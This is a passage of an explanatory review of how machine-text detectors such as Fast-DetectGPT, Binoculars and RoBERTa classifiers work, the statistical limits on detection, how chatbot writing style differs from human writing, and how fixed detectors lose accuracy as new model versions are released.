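# How fast machine-text detectors decay as new language models are released

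## How detectors work and what it means for one to decay

A machine-text detector is a program that judges whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of text. Teachers, publishers and websites use detectors, sometimes with serious consequences for the writer. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading artificial intelligence conference, ran every submission to its position paper track through a commercial detector and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review, as Nakajima and Mizuno note in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026).

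Detectors of this kind are about as old as fluent language models. OpenAI published one for the output of its GPT-2 model in 2019, and the accompanying report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), predicted a "cat and mouse game" between generation and detection. Nakajima and Mizuno list fourteen versions of OpenAI's main GPT-4 and GPT-5 text models, dated between June 2023 and June 2026. A version here means one fixed release, such as GPT-4o of May 2024, and a generation is a group of versions that share a major number or come from the same period. The generator is the model that produced the text being judged.

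A detector therefore soon has to classify text from versions its makers could not have tested it on. How badly it does on that text depends partly on how it works. Zero-shot detectors score a text with an existing language model and need no labelled examples. Trained detectors are classifiers that developers fit to texts of known origin.

### How a language model scores words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Glimpse* (2024), a method for running detectors on closed models, gives an example in which the model assigns 0.37 to "Joe", 0.24 to "Biden", 0.11 to "Donald" and the remainder to all other tokens after the word "President". To write, the program draws a token using these probabilities, appends it and repeats. To score an existing text, it records the probability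 of each token in the text. Any model with accessible probabilities can score any text, whoever wrote it.

Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, but that number is tiny, so researchers add up the logarithms and divide by the length to get the average log-probability. In the example, "Joe" contributes ln 0.37 = −0.99 and "Donald" contributes −2.21, while a word with a probability of one in a thousand would contribute −6.91. The average with its sign reversed is called log-perplexity, and a high log-perplexity means the text is improbable.

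### Zero-shot detectors

The simplest zero-shot detector flags any text whose average log-probability is above a threshold. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fast-DetectGPT* that this works because a language model reproduces the collective habits of a large body of writing and so favours probable words, whereas an individual writer chooses words to fit a meaning, without favouring probable ones.

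The rule fails when the prompt is odd. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector receives only the answer, and without the prompt, "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are unlikely to appear together. The open model Falcon gave the passage a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, so the rule would classify it as human-written.

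Fast-DetectGPT corrects for this by comparing each word with others that could have stood in its place. At every position a sampling model proposes alternatives, always given the real words that come before. A scoring model then assigns log-probabilities to the original passage and to the alternatives, 10,000 of them by default. The score, which Bao and colleagues call the conditional probability curvature, is

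d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where log p(x) is the log-probability of passage x under the scoring model, μ is the mean log-probability of the alternatives and σ is their standard deviation. The predecessor, DetectGPT, had to reword the passage about a hundred times and score each rewording from scratch. Fast-DetectGPT gets all its alternatives from the same predictions and ran 340 times faster.

Suppose a passage has twenty positions, and at each one a single model, used for both jobs, gives one word a probability of 0.6, another 0.3 and a third 0.1. A text that uses the most likely word all twenty times scores about 3.1. A text that uses the most likely word twelve times, the middle word six times and the least likely word twice, matching the probabilities exactly, scores 0. In experiments by Bao and colleagues, machine passages typically scored around 3 and human ones close to 0.

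Binoculars, the detector of Hans and colleagues, makes its correction by division and uses two closely related models:

B = log-perplexity of the text under model 1 / log cross-perplexity of models 1 and 2

To get the denominator, the program takes one model's probabilities for every possible next token at each position and calculates how improbable, on average, the other model would find a token drawn from them. This estimates how improbable a machine's own continuation would be. A strange topic raises both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio barely changes. Hans and colleagues count scores below 0.901 as machine text, and the capybara passage scored 0.73. The first chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* scores 2.72 / 2.75 = 0.99, well above the threshold, so it counts as human. The US Constitution scores 0.67 / 0.88 = 0.76 and is misclassified as machine text because language models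 have largely memorised it.

Neither method trains on any generator's output, but both can go out of date because they rely on scoring models from a particular time. Fast-DetectGPT began with GPT-J and GPT-Neo, and Binoculars with a pair of Falcon models. *SPADE* (2026), a detection paper that uses both methods as baselines, also runs them with Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *EvoBench* that zero-shot methods depend heavily on how well the scoring model aligns with the generator, and that updates to the generator can reduce this alignment. "Binoculars" therefore refers to a method that can be run with different scoring models, while a frozen zero-shot detector, one that nobody updates, consists of the method, particular scoring models and a threshold.

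### Trained detectors

Most trained detectors in the research literature start from RoBERTa or a similar model. RoBERTa is a language model that was trained to fill in masked words and does not generate text. Its base version has 125 million parameters. OpenAI's 2019 detector was a RoBERTa classifier.

Nakajima and Mizuno document a recent one in detail. They took 4,000 abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT. Each of 23 generator versions then reduced the abstracts to lists of key points and expanded each list into a new paragraph. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, call such counterparts "mirrors" and describe them as standard practice. Because the human text and its mirror share a subject, the classifier has to separate them by their writing rather than their topic. Nakajima and Mizuno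 also converted curved quotation marks, dashes and similar marks to one plain form throughout, so the classifier could not rely on those differences either.

The program cuts each abstract into tokens and keeps at most 512. RoBERTa turns these into a list of numbers, and an added final layer turns the list into one score. When the score disagrees with the label, the standard training procedure adjusts the network's weights slightly. Nakajima and Mizuno made four training passes over 3,164 pairs and kept another 791 papers for testing, so that no paper was used for both.

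No one specifies which features of the wording the classifier should use. It may learn patterns that many language models share, or patterns peculiar to the versions in its training set, and its training accuracy will be the same either way. Ren and colleagues state formally that many classifiers may perfectly separate human text from the machine text available in training, and that some of those will fail once the machine text changes.

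### Thresholds and error rates

Each of these detectors gives a text a score, which is compared with a threshold to reach a verdict. In *RAID* (2024), a shared benchmark for detectors, a text that scores at or above the threshold counts as machine-written, though for Binoculars the direction is reversed. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts that the detector catches at that threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. Moving the threshold so that more texts count as machine-written raises both rates.

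A round-number threshold such as 0.5 can give different detectors very different FPRs. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures from RAID showing that, at a threshold of 0.5, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.2% of human texts and Binoculars flagged none. Comparing how many machine texts each one catches at that threshold would be close to meaningless. Careful testers therefore choose the FPR first, then use human texts to find the threshold that produces it. RAID uses an FPR of 5%. Nakajima and Mizuno use 1%, setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores for thousands of human abstracts from outside the training set.

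Many papers instead report the AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine text above a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, including those that no editor could use. The following invented scores, for 100 human and 100 machine texts, show how this can mislead.

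| Score | Human texts | Machine texts | FPR if the threshold is the bottom of this band | TPR at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 1 | 15 | 1% | 15% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 9 | 60 | 10% | 75% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 30 | 20 | 40% | 95% |
| 0.0 to 0.3 | 60 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

This detector has an AUROC of 0.88, which means that the machine text scores higher in 88% of all pairings of a machine text with a human text, counting ties within a band as half. Despite this fairly high AUROC, the detector misses 85 out of 100 machine texts at an FPR of 1%, because nine human texts fall in the same band as most of the machine texts.

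A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most machine texts at a low false positive rate. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) reports a detector that had an AUROC of 0.89 on one task but caught fewer than 20% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. In the paper's pooled results, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.85 and caught 58% of machine texts at that rate, while LogRank, an older zero-shot method, had an AUROC of 0.78 and caught 9%. Readers therefore can't calculate the number of missed texts from a published fall in AUROC between versions unless they also have the detector's scores.

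### What a lower TPR does to a screen

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which 100 are machine-written, and its detector has an FPR of 1%. The detector wrongly flags 9 of the 900 human manuscripts. If its TPR is 95%, it also flags 95 machine-written ones, so roughly one flag in twelve is wrong. If the TPR drops to 27%, it flags only 27 machine-written manuscripts and still wrongly flags 9 human ones, so one flag in four is wrong and 73 machine-written manuscripts go undetected. The lower TPR is realistic, since Nakajima and Mizuno measured 26.6% on GPT-5 rewrites with a detector trained only on OpenAI's earlier versions.

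The editors would have trouble noticing the decay. They would see the number of flags fall from 104 to 36, but that could also happen if authors had largely stopped using language models. A larger share of the remaining flags would be wrong if machine writing were rarer. With 20 machine-written manuscripts in the 1,000, the weakened detector would produce about five correct flags and ten false ones.

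### Three meanings of decay

People say that detectors decay when they mean any of three things, and each needs its own kind of test.

Staleness loss is the detection lost because a detector was never trained on the model version it is tested on. It equals the gap in TPR, on the same texts, between a frozen detector and one of the same design trained on the new version. The second detector serves as a control, because the frozen detector's TPR could also fall if newer versions write more like people. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran this control, detectors trained on the version they were tested on reached a median TPR of 99.9% across the 23 versions, compared with the frozen detector's 26.6% on GPT-5, so nearly all of the GPT-5 failure was staleness.

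A frozen detector can also go wrong on human text, because people's writing changes over time. A threshold that gave an FPR of 1% on old abstracts may give a different rate on new ones. Correcting the threshold is difficult because, as Ren and colleagues point out, recent text that is certainly human is now hard to obtain.

The remaining difference is what still separates a version's text from human text, and the control detector is the instrument for measuring it. Testers fit a fresh detector to each version in turn and check whether its TPR falls along the series. Ren and colleagues give the mathematics behind this:

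balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on human texts and its accuracy on machine texts. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two kinds of text, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The bound implies that a true balanced accuracy of 99% requires a TV of at least 0.98 for that type of text and way of prompting. A poor result proves much less, since a newly trained detector might fail because the two kinds of text no longer differ or because it is too weak to find the difference.

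This control is harder to arrange for zero-shot detectors. The nearest equivalent is to have the generator score its own text, which Bao and colleagues call the white-box setting. Closed models do not expose all the probabilities this requires, so *Glimpse* estimates the missing ones. When a zero-shot detector does worse on successive versions of a closed model, the drop may come partly from staleness and partly from a real narrowing of the difference between human and machine text.

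The remaining sense of decay concerns commercial services, whose makers replace the model without renaming the product. Pangram, the detector that NeurIPS used, retired version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026, just after Nakajima and Mizuno finished testing it. Two tests of Pangram a year apart may therefore test different detectors, and a change in the results could come from new generators, a retrained detector or a changed threshold. To isolate the service's own changes, a tester has to submit the same texts at intervals and record the detector's version each time. To learn whether the maker keeps up with new generators, the tester has to submit text from each one soon after its release and again some months later. A test of many generators on a single date can't answer either question, but it does show which generators the service was missing at the time.

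## Whether better models must write more like people

If a language model wrote exactly as people do, no detector could separate its text from theirs. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem about models that come close to this and used it to argue that detection will get harder as models improve. The theorem is sound, but the argument also depends on the premise that better models write more like people, and most later measurements of chatbot text are evidence against that premise.

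### A ceiling on every detector

The theorem uses TV, the total variation distance between human and machine text. To define it exactly, take any property that a text can have, such as containing the word "delve", and compare the share of human texts with that property to the share of machine texts. TV is the largest gap that any property can produce, however complicated the property. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, writes this as a maximum over events. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives an equivalent formula that is easier to picture:

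TV = 1 − Σ min(P_H(x), P_A(x))

P_H(x) is the probability that the human source produces text x, and P_A(x) is the probability that the model does. The sum over all possible texts measures how much the two distributions overlap.

Getting a flag from a particular detector is also a property of a text. The detector's TPR and FPR are the shares of machine and human texts with that property, so they cannot differ by more than TV:

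TPR ≤ FPR + TV

The AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. The highest curve that the inequality allows starts at TV and climbs in a straight line until it reaches 1, and the area under it gives the theorem:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. With a TV of 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than chance. The limit is stricter for an editor who can accept only a 1% FPR.

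| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

Even the best detector may not reach the ceiling. If 50% of human sentences and 60% of a model's sentences contain a comma, and the sentences differ in no other way, the TV is 0.1. The best possible detector flags the sentences with commas and has an AUROC of 0.55.

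The inequality also gives a lower bound on TV from a detector's measured performance. Nakajima and Mizuno's freshly trained detectors had a median TPR of 99.9% at an FPR of 1%. Sampling error aside, that requires a TV of at least about 0.99 for the typical version they tested. For machine rewrites of scientific abstracts, then, the inequality's limit on detection is still too high to matter.

### Many texts from one source

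The ceiling applies to a single text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied a month later that a detector can often examine many texts from one source, such as all the posts of a social media account, and that small differences then add up. Let δ be the TV for one sample and ε the AUROC that the tester wants. The number of independent samples needed is

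n ≥ (1/δ²) ln(2 / (1 − ε))

For a TV of 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.9, this comes to 100 × ln 20, or about 300 samples. Halving the TV to 0.05 raises the number to about 1,200.

The comma example shows why this works. Of 300 human sentences, about 150 will have a comma, against about 180 of 300 sentences from the model. A rule that blames the model whenever the count exceeds 165 goes wrong about 4% of the time in each direction, although any one sentence reveals almost nothing. (The formula is cautious. The AUROC in this example would be about 0.99.)

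Chakraborty and colleagues also tested existing detectors on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, and found that AUROC rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the detectors received more text. Schnell sees no contradiction between the two theorems. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the distributions of human and machine text move closer together, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence is needed to exploit the remaining separation.

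More samples from each author can even make an outdated detector useful again. Nakajima and Mizuno's frozen detector caught 26.6% of GPT-5 rewrites at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose a journal holds ten manuscripts from each author and investigates anyone with two or more flagged manuscripts. If the detector's errors are independent, the journal will investigate 79% of authors who always used GPT-5 and 0.4% of those who never used a model.

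The weak point of Chakraborty and colleagues' result is its assumption that samples are independent. Sentences in one essay share an author and a topic, so a 300-sentence essay contains far less evidence than 300 sentences written on separate occasions. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, and more samples are needed when the dependence is stronger.

A person's writing habits also carry over from one text to the next. Schnell recounts a 2023 test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The average false positive rate was 61.3%, and all seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays. If an author's style draws a flag on 20% of manuscripts instead of 1%, the rule of two flags in ten would wrongly single out that author 62% of the time, and collecting more manuscripts under the same rule would increase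 that chance. Schnell argues that human writing has no single distribution. Some groups of writers are closer to a given model than others, and a detector for general use has to work for all of them.

### Imitation and capability

Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming more advanced models "mimicking" a given body of human text can have a smaller TV from it. They tested this in two simple settings. First, they trained small neural networks of several sizes on artificial sequences of three tokens, for which they could calculate TV exactly. Then they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with WebText, a collection of web pages. They could not estimate probabilities for whole texts, so they divided the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each token with its group's label. In both experiments, TV fell as the models grew.

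The GPT-2 result is weak evidence about real text because it merges words into only five groups, which discards almost all information about word choice. Merging words cannot increase TV, so the estimates are lower bounds on the true distance, and they can shrink even if the true distance does not.

A bigger limitation is that both experiments used base models, which have been trained only to predict text. The premise is reasonable for these models because training rewards them for assigning a high probability to the word that came next. The best possible score goes to a model whose probabilities match those of the training text, so a base model improves by imitating that text more closely.

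Chatbots go through further training, called post-training. Developers usually start with instruction tuning, which trains the base model on instructions paired with good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to give answers that human raters prefer. A model can improve at this by being clearer or more thorough than most writers. Neither procedure directly rewards the model for using each grammatical construction as often as people do. Whether better chatbots write more like people therefore depends largely on how post-training changes their style. Researchers can measure that change whenever a developer releases both the base model and its tuned version.

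### Base models against their tuned versions

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, started with 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, fiction, news and television scripts. They took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each text, gave six models the first chunk and asked for 500 more words in the same style. They used the real second chunk as the human comparison. They discarded every text for which any model refused or gave unusable output, which left 8,290. In these they counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to describe varieties of English, such as hedging phrases and nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, like "development").

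GPT-4o used nominalisations at 2.1 times the human rate and present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", at 5.3 times. Its vocabulary differed even more from that of human writers. The word "tapestry" appeared at 155 times the human rate and in 23% of GPT-4o's outputs, regardless of genre.

The experiment also included base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 at two sizes. The base models used most features at roughly human rates, while the tuned models' rates were much further from human ones and reflected several of GPT-4o's preferences. A simple classifier that added up the features separated base-model text from human text with about 75% accuracy, compared with well over 90% for the tuned models. A classifier that could use combinations of features did better on the base models, so their text was also distinguishable from human text.

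Model size made little difference to writing style. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scores better on benchmarks than the 8-billion-parameter one, but it generally departed from human style in the same ways. When Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier to identify whether a text came from a person or one of the six models, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Most of its mistakes came from confusing two sizes of the same model. It mistook only 4.2% of machine texts for human ones.

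Other comparisons give similar results. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 matched human writing best overall, and OpenAI's davinci-002, the oldest base model in the comparison, also did very well. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares how base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings. The post-trained continuations shared less phrasing with a large body of human text, and detectors flagged more of them. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports a similar but small effect for a single detector trained on eight variants of a model. The detector's accuracy was lowest on the base model, at 97.33%, and perfect on some of the post-trained variants.

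Models also lean towards formal prose when they edit human text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models told to make only minimal edits to essays still increased adjective use by 40–87% and cut pronoun use by 31–56%. People revising essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

These experiments compare stages of training. Generations are harder to compare because the kind of model changed over time too. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares two generations with human news writing, but the older models are base models and the newer ones are instruction-tuned, so it can't separate the effect of age from that of tuning. The comparison is still relevant to the models people actually used at each time. The paper also reviews earlier research and concludes that gains in fluency may have reduced the variety of models' vocabulary and style.

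Low variety is itself a difference from human writing, and several 2026 measurements show it in machine text. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) measures 67 linguistic features in five kinds of English. The models varied less than people in every kind except spoken English. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) finds that people use a wider range of words and phrases. In its larger collections, the phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the machine text and 870 times in the human text.

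The best counter-evidence comes from changing the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) had current models write messages that sounded like a private group chat, and compared them with students' real messages. The machine messages relied more on verbs and had a more diverse vocabulary, the reverse of the formal, noun-heavy style that Reinhart and colleagues describe. That style may belong partly to older models and partly to the assistant's usual manner. Because the machine messages still differed measurably from the students', the experiment does not show that TV had become small, but a detector built around formality could fail on a current model with a suitable prompt.

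### Telling one model from another

If models were all approaching human writing, they would also be approaching each other. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how different they are. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 and collected 11,000 responses from each. They then trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model to identify which model wrote each response. On the remaining responses, it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When choosing only between GPT-4o and Claude, it was right 99.3% of the time.

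This result limits how close both models can be to human writing, even though the test contained no human text. An accuracy of 99.3% requires a TV distance of at least 0.986 between GPT-4o and Claude. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of the two models' distances from any third distribution, including human writing. So at least one of the models must be 0.49 or more from human writing, whichever human writers are used for the comparison.

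The responses were answers to chat prompts, and they differed partly in layout. When Sun and colleagues deleted all the words and kept only the formatting, such as headings and bullet points, a classifier still identified the source 73.1% of the time. When they instead kept the words and removed punctuation and formatting, accuracy was 95.1%. It was still 88.9% when they also shuffled the words, so much of a model's signature is how often it uses each word. After another model paraphrased all the responses, a classifier trained on the paraphrases reached 91.4%. On one-paragraph summaries, accuracy dropped to 58.1%.

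Post-training also affects how a model writes. Among four open models, the classifier identified the tuned versions 96.3% of the time and the base versions 87.3% of the time, but the two groups were given different prompts, which may account for some of the gap. Two further experiments by Sun and colleagues give better evidence. When they fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of a classifier at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. In both experiments, style depended more on the fine-tuning data than on the base model. A developer could presumably make a model write more or less like people by choosing different data, without necessarily changing its ability.

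Models are harder to tell apart when they only polish human text. In *Beyond Via* (2026), classifiers tested on scientific abstracts were around 80–90% accurate with two models and about 60% accurate with four classes. They also quite often mistook human abstracts for machine ones. A polished abstract keeps much of the author's wording, so it should be closer to human text than one a model writes from scratch.

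The newest models still have recognisable styles. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports that when six models wrote reviews in imitation of particular people, the reviews formed six separate clusters on a map of stylistic similarity. Such maps distort distances, so the clusters are evidence that the models differ but don't show by how much.

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) measures the distance between models with Burrows' Delta, a standard measure that compares how often texts use common words. Each Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own lab. With one exception, the newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax releases were 0.21–0.24 from their nearest Claude or GPT model, closer than the same labs' earlier releases, which were at least 0.27 away. Two random halves of one model's texts are about 0.2 apart, so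 the remaining gap is very small.

Models from different labs can evidently come to resemble each other, but this doesn't show that they are writing more like people. The fine-tuning experiments of Sun and colleagues suggest that training on the outputs of Claude or GPT would produce the same pattern. *Frontier models need only one text* mentions another possible cause, which is that recent models from several labs have adopted a dense style that saves tokens. People find that style harder to read, so it is unlikely to be a step towards ordinary human prose.

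### The rise and fall of "delve"

Published writing gives a longer record, since authors began using chatbots soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 for words that had suddenly become more common. Using a method from studies of excess deaths, they extended each word's 2021 and 2022 trend to 2024 and compared the projection with the actual frequency. In an earlier version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), they found "delves" in 28 times as many abstracts as expected and "underscores" in 10.9 times as many. Nearly all the words that surged in 2024 were matters of style, and two thirds of these were verbs, whereas the words that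 surged during the Covid pandemic were mostly about the subject, such as "respiratory".

The excess also gives a minimum for the use of language models. If the share of abstracts containing the word "potential" is 4.5 percentage points higher than projected, models probably processed at least 4.5% of abstracts. By combining words, Kobak and colleagues concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. The many-samples reply applies here because a small shift in the frequency of "potential" is unmistakable across a million abstracts, even though the word is no evidence that any particular author used a model.

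Some of these marker words have since become less common. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tracks 17 of them in the papers of CHI, a conference on how people interact with computers. By 2024, 11 had more than doubled from their frequency in 2021 and 2022. By 2026, only six words were at that level, and seven of the original 11, most clearly "delve", had dropped below where they started.

Marker words could become rarer because fewer authors use language models or because assisted papers contain fewer of these words. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, separated these possibilities using 392 papers whose authors disclosed that they had used a model. From these papers they measured, quarter by quarter, how much more often assisted papers use marker words than unassisted ones. They then fitted a statistical model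 to 207,111 astronomy papers, allowing both this excess and the share of assisted papers to change over time. The excess more than halved between 2023 and 2026, while the share of assisted papers kept growing. Saad and Ting estimate that share at 54% for 2025, or higher under other assumptions about how the words' frequency would have changed without language models.

Researchers disagree about why some of the words that models favour became less common. Saad and Ting cite Geng and Trotta, who showed that "delve" declined after it became notorious in early 2024 while other such words kept rising, and who concluded that authors were adapting. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* instead attributes the change to the models, because only some of the words declined, and treats the 2024 peak as characteristic of one model generation. But the pattern fits either explanation, because authors avoiding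 the notorious words would keep using the lesser-known ones.

Marker words as a group have stayed elevated longer than the best-known ones. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, rechecked the 379 marker words that the earlier project had found in 2024 abstracts, and almost all were still above their old frequency in 2025. Many are ordinary words, such as "these", which appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with a projected 33%. By combining only the listed words whose frequency fell below a chosen threshold, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of a language model by the end of 2025. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which covers 1.8 million articles, reports that marker words appeared 81.8% more often than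 projected between March 2023 and December 2025, while four control words fell 15.6% below their projection. Many words outside the marker list also rose.

The decline of "delve" shows how a detector can go stale. One that relied on the words models overused in 2023 and 2024 would miss more and more machine text, while one trained on newer output could learn the words that newer models overuse. We can't infer from one word's decline whether machine text has become more like human writing overall, because other differences may have grown in the meantime.

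That distance can also shrink if human writing changes. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that people may pick up a model's style from reading its text, or may deliberately avoid the words it overuses, and that no one knows which effect is stronger. An analysis of more than 880,000 texts by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues, described in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), found that using language models makes people's writing styles more alike. If unaided writing also became more like machine text, TV would fall even if the models never changed.

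### The distance between versions

The theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues limits how well the best possible detector can do with a given model and a given group of writers. That limit can stay fixed across model releases while a real detector fails completely. If one version of a model used "delve" in every text, its successor used "underscore" in every text, and people used neither word, the total variation distance from human writing would be 1 for both versions, so perfect detection would always be possible. But a detector that looked only for "delve" and was never updated would catch every text from the first version and none from the second.

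The definition of TV does put a limit on this kind of loss, but it involves a different distance. A detector's TPR on each version is the share of that version's texts with a certain property, namely that the detector flags them. The TPR can therefore change by no more than the TV between the two versions:

|TPR on new version − TPR on old version| ≤ TV(old version, new version)

A frozen detector loses little accuracy if an update barely changes a model's writing. When the writing changes a lot, the detector may lose nearly all its accuracy or none, depending on whether the features it relies on changed. Even closely related models can differ enough to allow a large loss. When Sun and colleagues compared pairs of Qwen2.5 models that differed only in size, their classifier told them apart with 63.1% to 85.5% accuracy, and the upper figure implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least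 0.71.

No theorem predicts how much the next release's text will differ from the last one's, or in which features. Researchers can estimate part of the difference by comparing word frequencies between versions, but they have to run a detector on the new versions to learn how quickly it loses accuracy.

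## Fixed detectors tested on successive model versions

OpenAI published an early test of this kind with GPT-2, which it released in four sizes during 2019, from the smallest in February to the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* describes a simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs. It was 88% accurate on the smallest model's text and 74% accurate on the largest's, where guessing would give 50%. When GPT-2 could choose only among the 40 most probable tokens at each step, its accuracy was 97% and 93%. A RoBERTa classifier reached about 95% on the largest model, so the simple classifier had missed much of the difference between that model's text and human writing.

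OpenAI's researchers also trained RoBERTa classifiers on text from one size of GPT-2 and tested them on text from the others. A classifier trained on the smallest model was 99.3% accurate on that model's text and 79.3% accurate on the largest model's. A classifier trained on the largest model was at least 96% accurate on all four sizes. The smallest model was released in February and the largest in November, so a detector trained on the first release and never updated could have lost 20 points of accuracy in that time. In May, before releasing the two largest models, OpenAI published samples from all four sizes, which gave developers a way to avoid this loss.

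Zero-shot detectors do not train on any generator's text, so they seemed to offer a way around the problem. In Bao and colleagues' original experiments, Fast-DetectGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on ChatGPT and 0.91 on GPT-4. Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's text at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Later researchers tested both methods on newer model versions.

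### EvoBench

Yu and colleagues built EvoBench to measure how well detectors work as a model family changes. It covers 29 versions in seven families: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet, Qwen, Llama 3 and Llama 2. The first six consist mainly of their makers' successive releases. The Llama 2 family consists of variants that developers made by fine-tuning the model or pruning it (removing parts of the network to make it smaller).

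Each model version generated 150 texts for each of five datasets by continuing news articles, stories and peer reviews from their opening words, answering biomedical questions, and rewording social media posts. Each batch has 150 human texts for comparison. Yu and colleagues ran 14 detectors, five trained and nine zero-shot, on these texts.

They summarise each detector's record on a family in a score called EMG, for Evolving Model Generalization:

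EMG = 100 × μ / (σ + 1)

One version of the family serves as the base. The tester subtracts the detector's AUROC on the base from its AUROC on each other version. The mean of these changes is μ, and their standard deviation is σ. For Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-4o, the changes are −0.026, −0.065, −0.058 and +0.003, so μ is −0.037, σ is 0.027 and the EMG is −3.6. Because σ is tiny compared with 1, the EMG is close to the mean change in AUROC multiplied by 100.

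The following table gives the AUROC, averaged over the five datasets, for Fast-DetectGPT and for RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing model that was being trained to evade it.

| Family and versions, in order | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: June 2023, November 2023, January 2024, April 2024 | 0.78, 0.79, 0.78, 0.77 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.79, 0.76 |
| GPT-4o: May 2024, August 2024, November 2024, web version | 0.80, 0.77, 0.73, 0.74 | 0.79, 0.80, 0.75, 0.77 |
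| Claude Haiku: March 2024, October 2024 | 0.91, 0.65 | 0.84, 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet: February 2024, June 2024, October 2024 | 0.85, 0.86, 0.76 | 0.80, 0.78, 0.73 |
| Qwen with 7 billion parameters: 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.80, 0.82, 0.83 | 0.71, 0.73, 0.73 |
| Llama with 70 billion parameters: 3.1, 3.3 | 0.89, 0.88 | 0.80, 0.81 |

With 150 texts of each kind per dataset, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about 0.03 between two of these averages. Fast-DetectGPT's results on GPT-4 are therefore flat, and its gain on Qwen is borderline. Its losses on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and above all Claude Haiku are too large to be noise. (Yu and colleagues print the Haiku loss as 25.6%, but it is 0.256 on the AUROC scale.)

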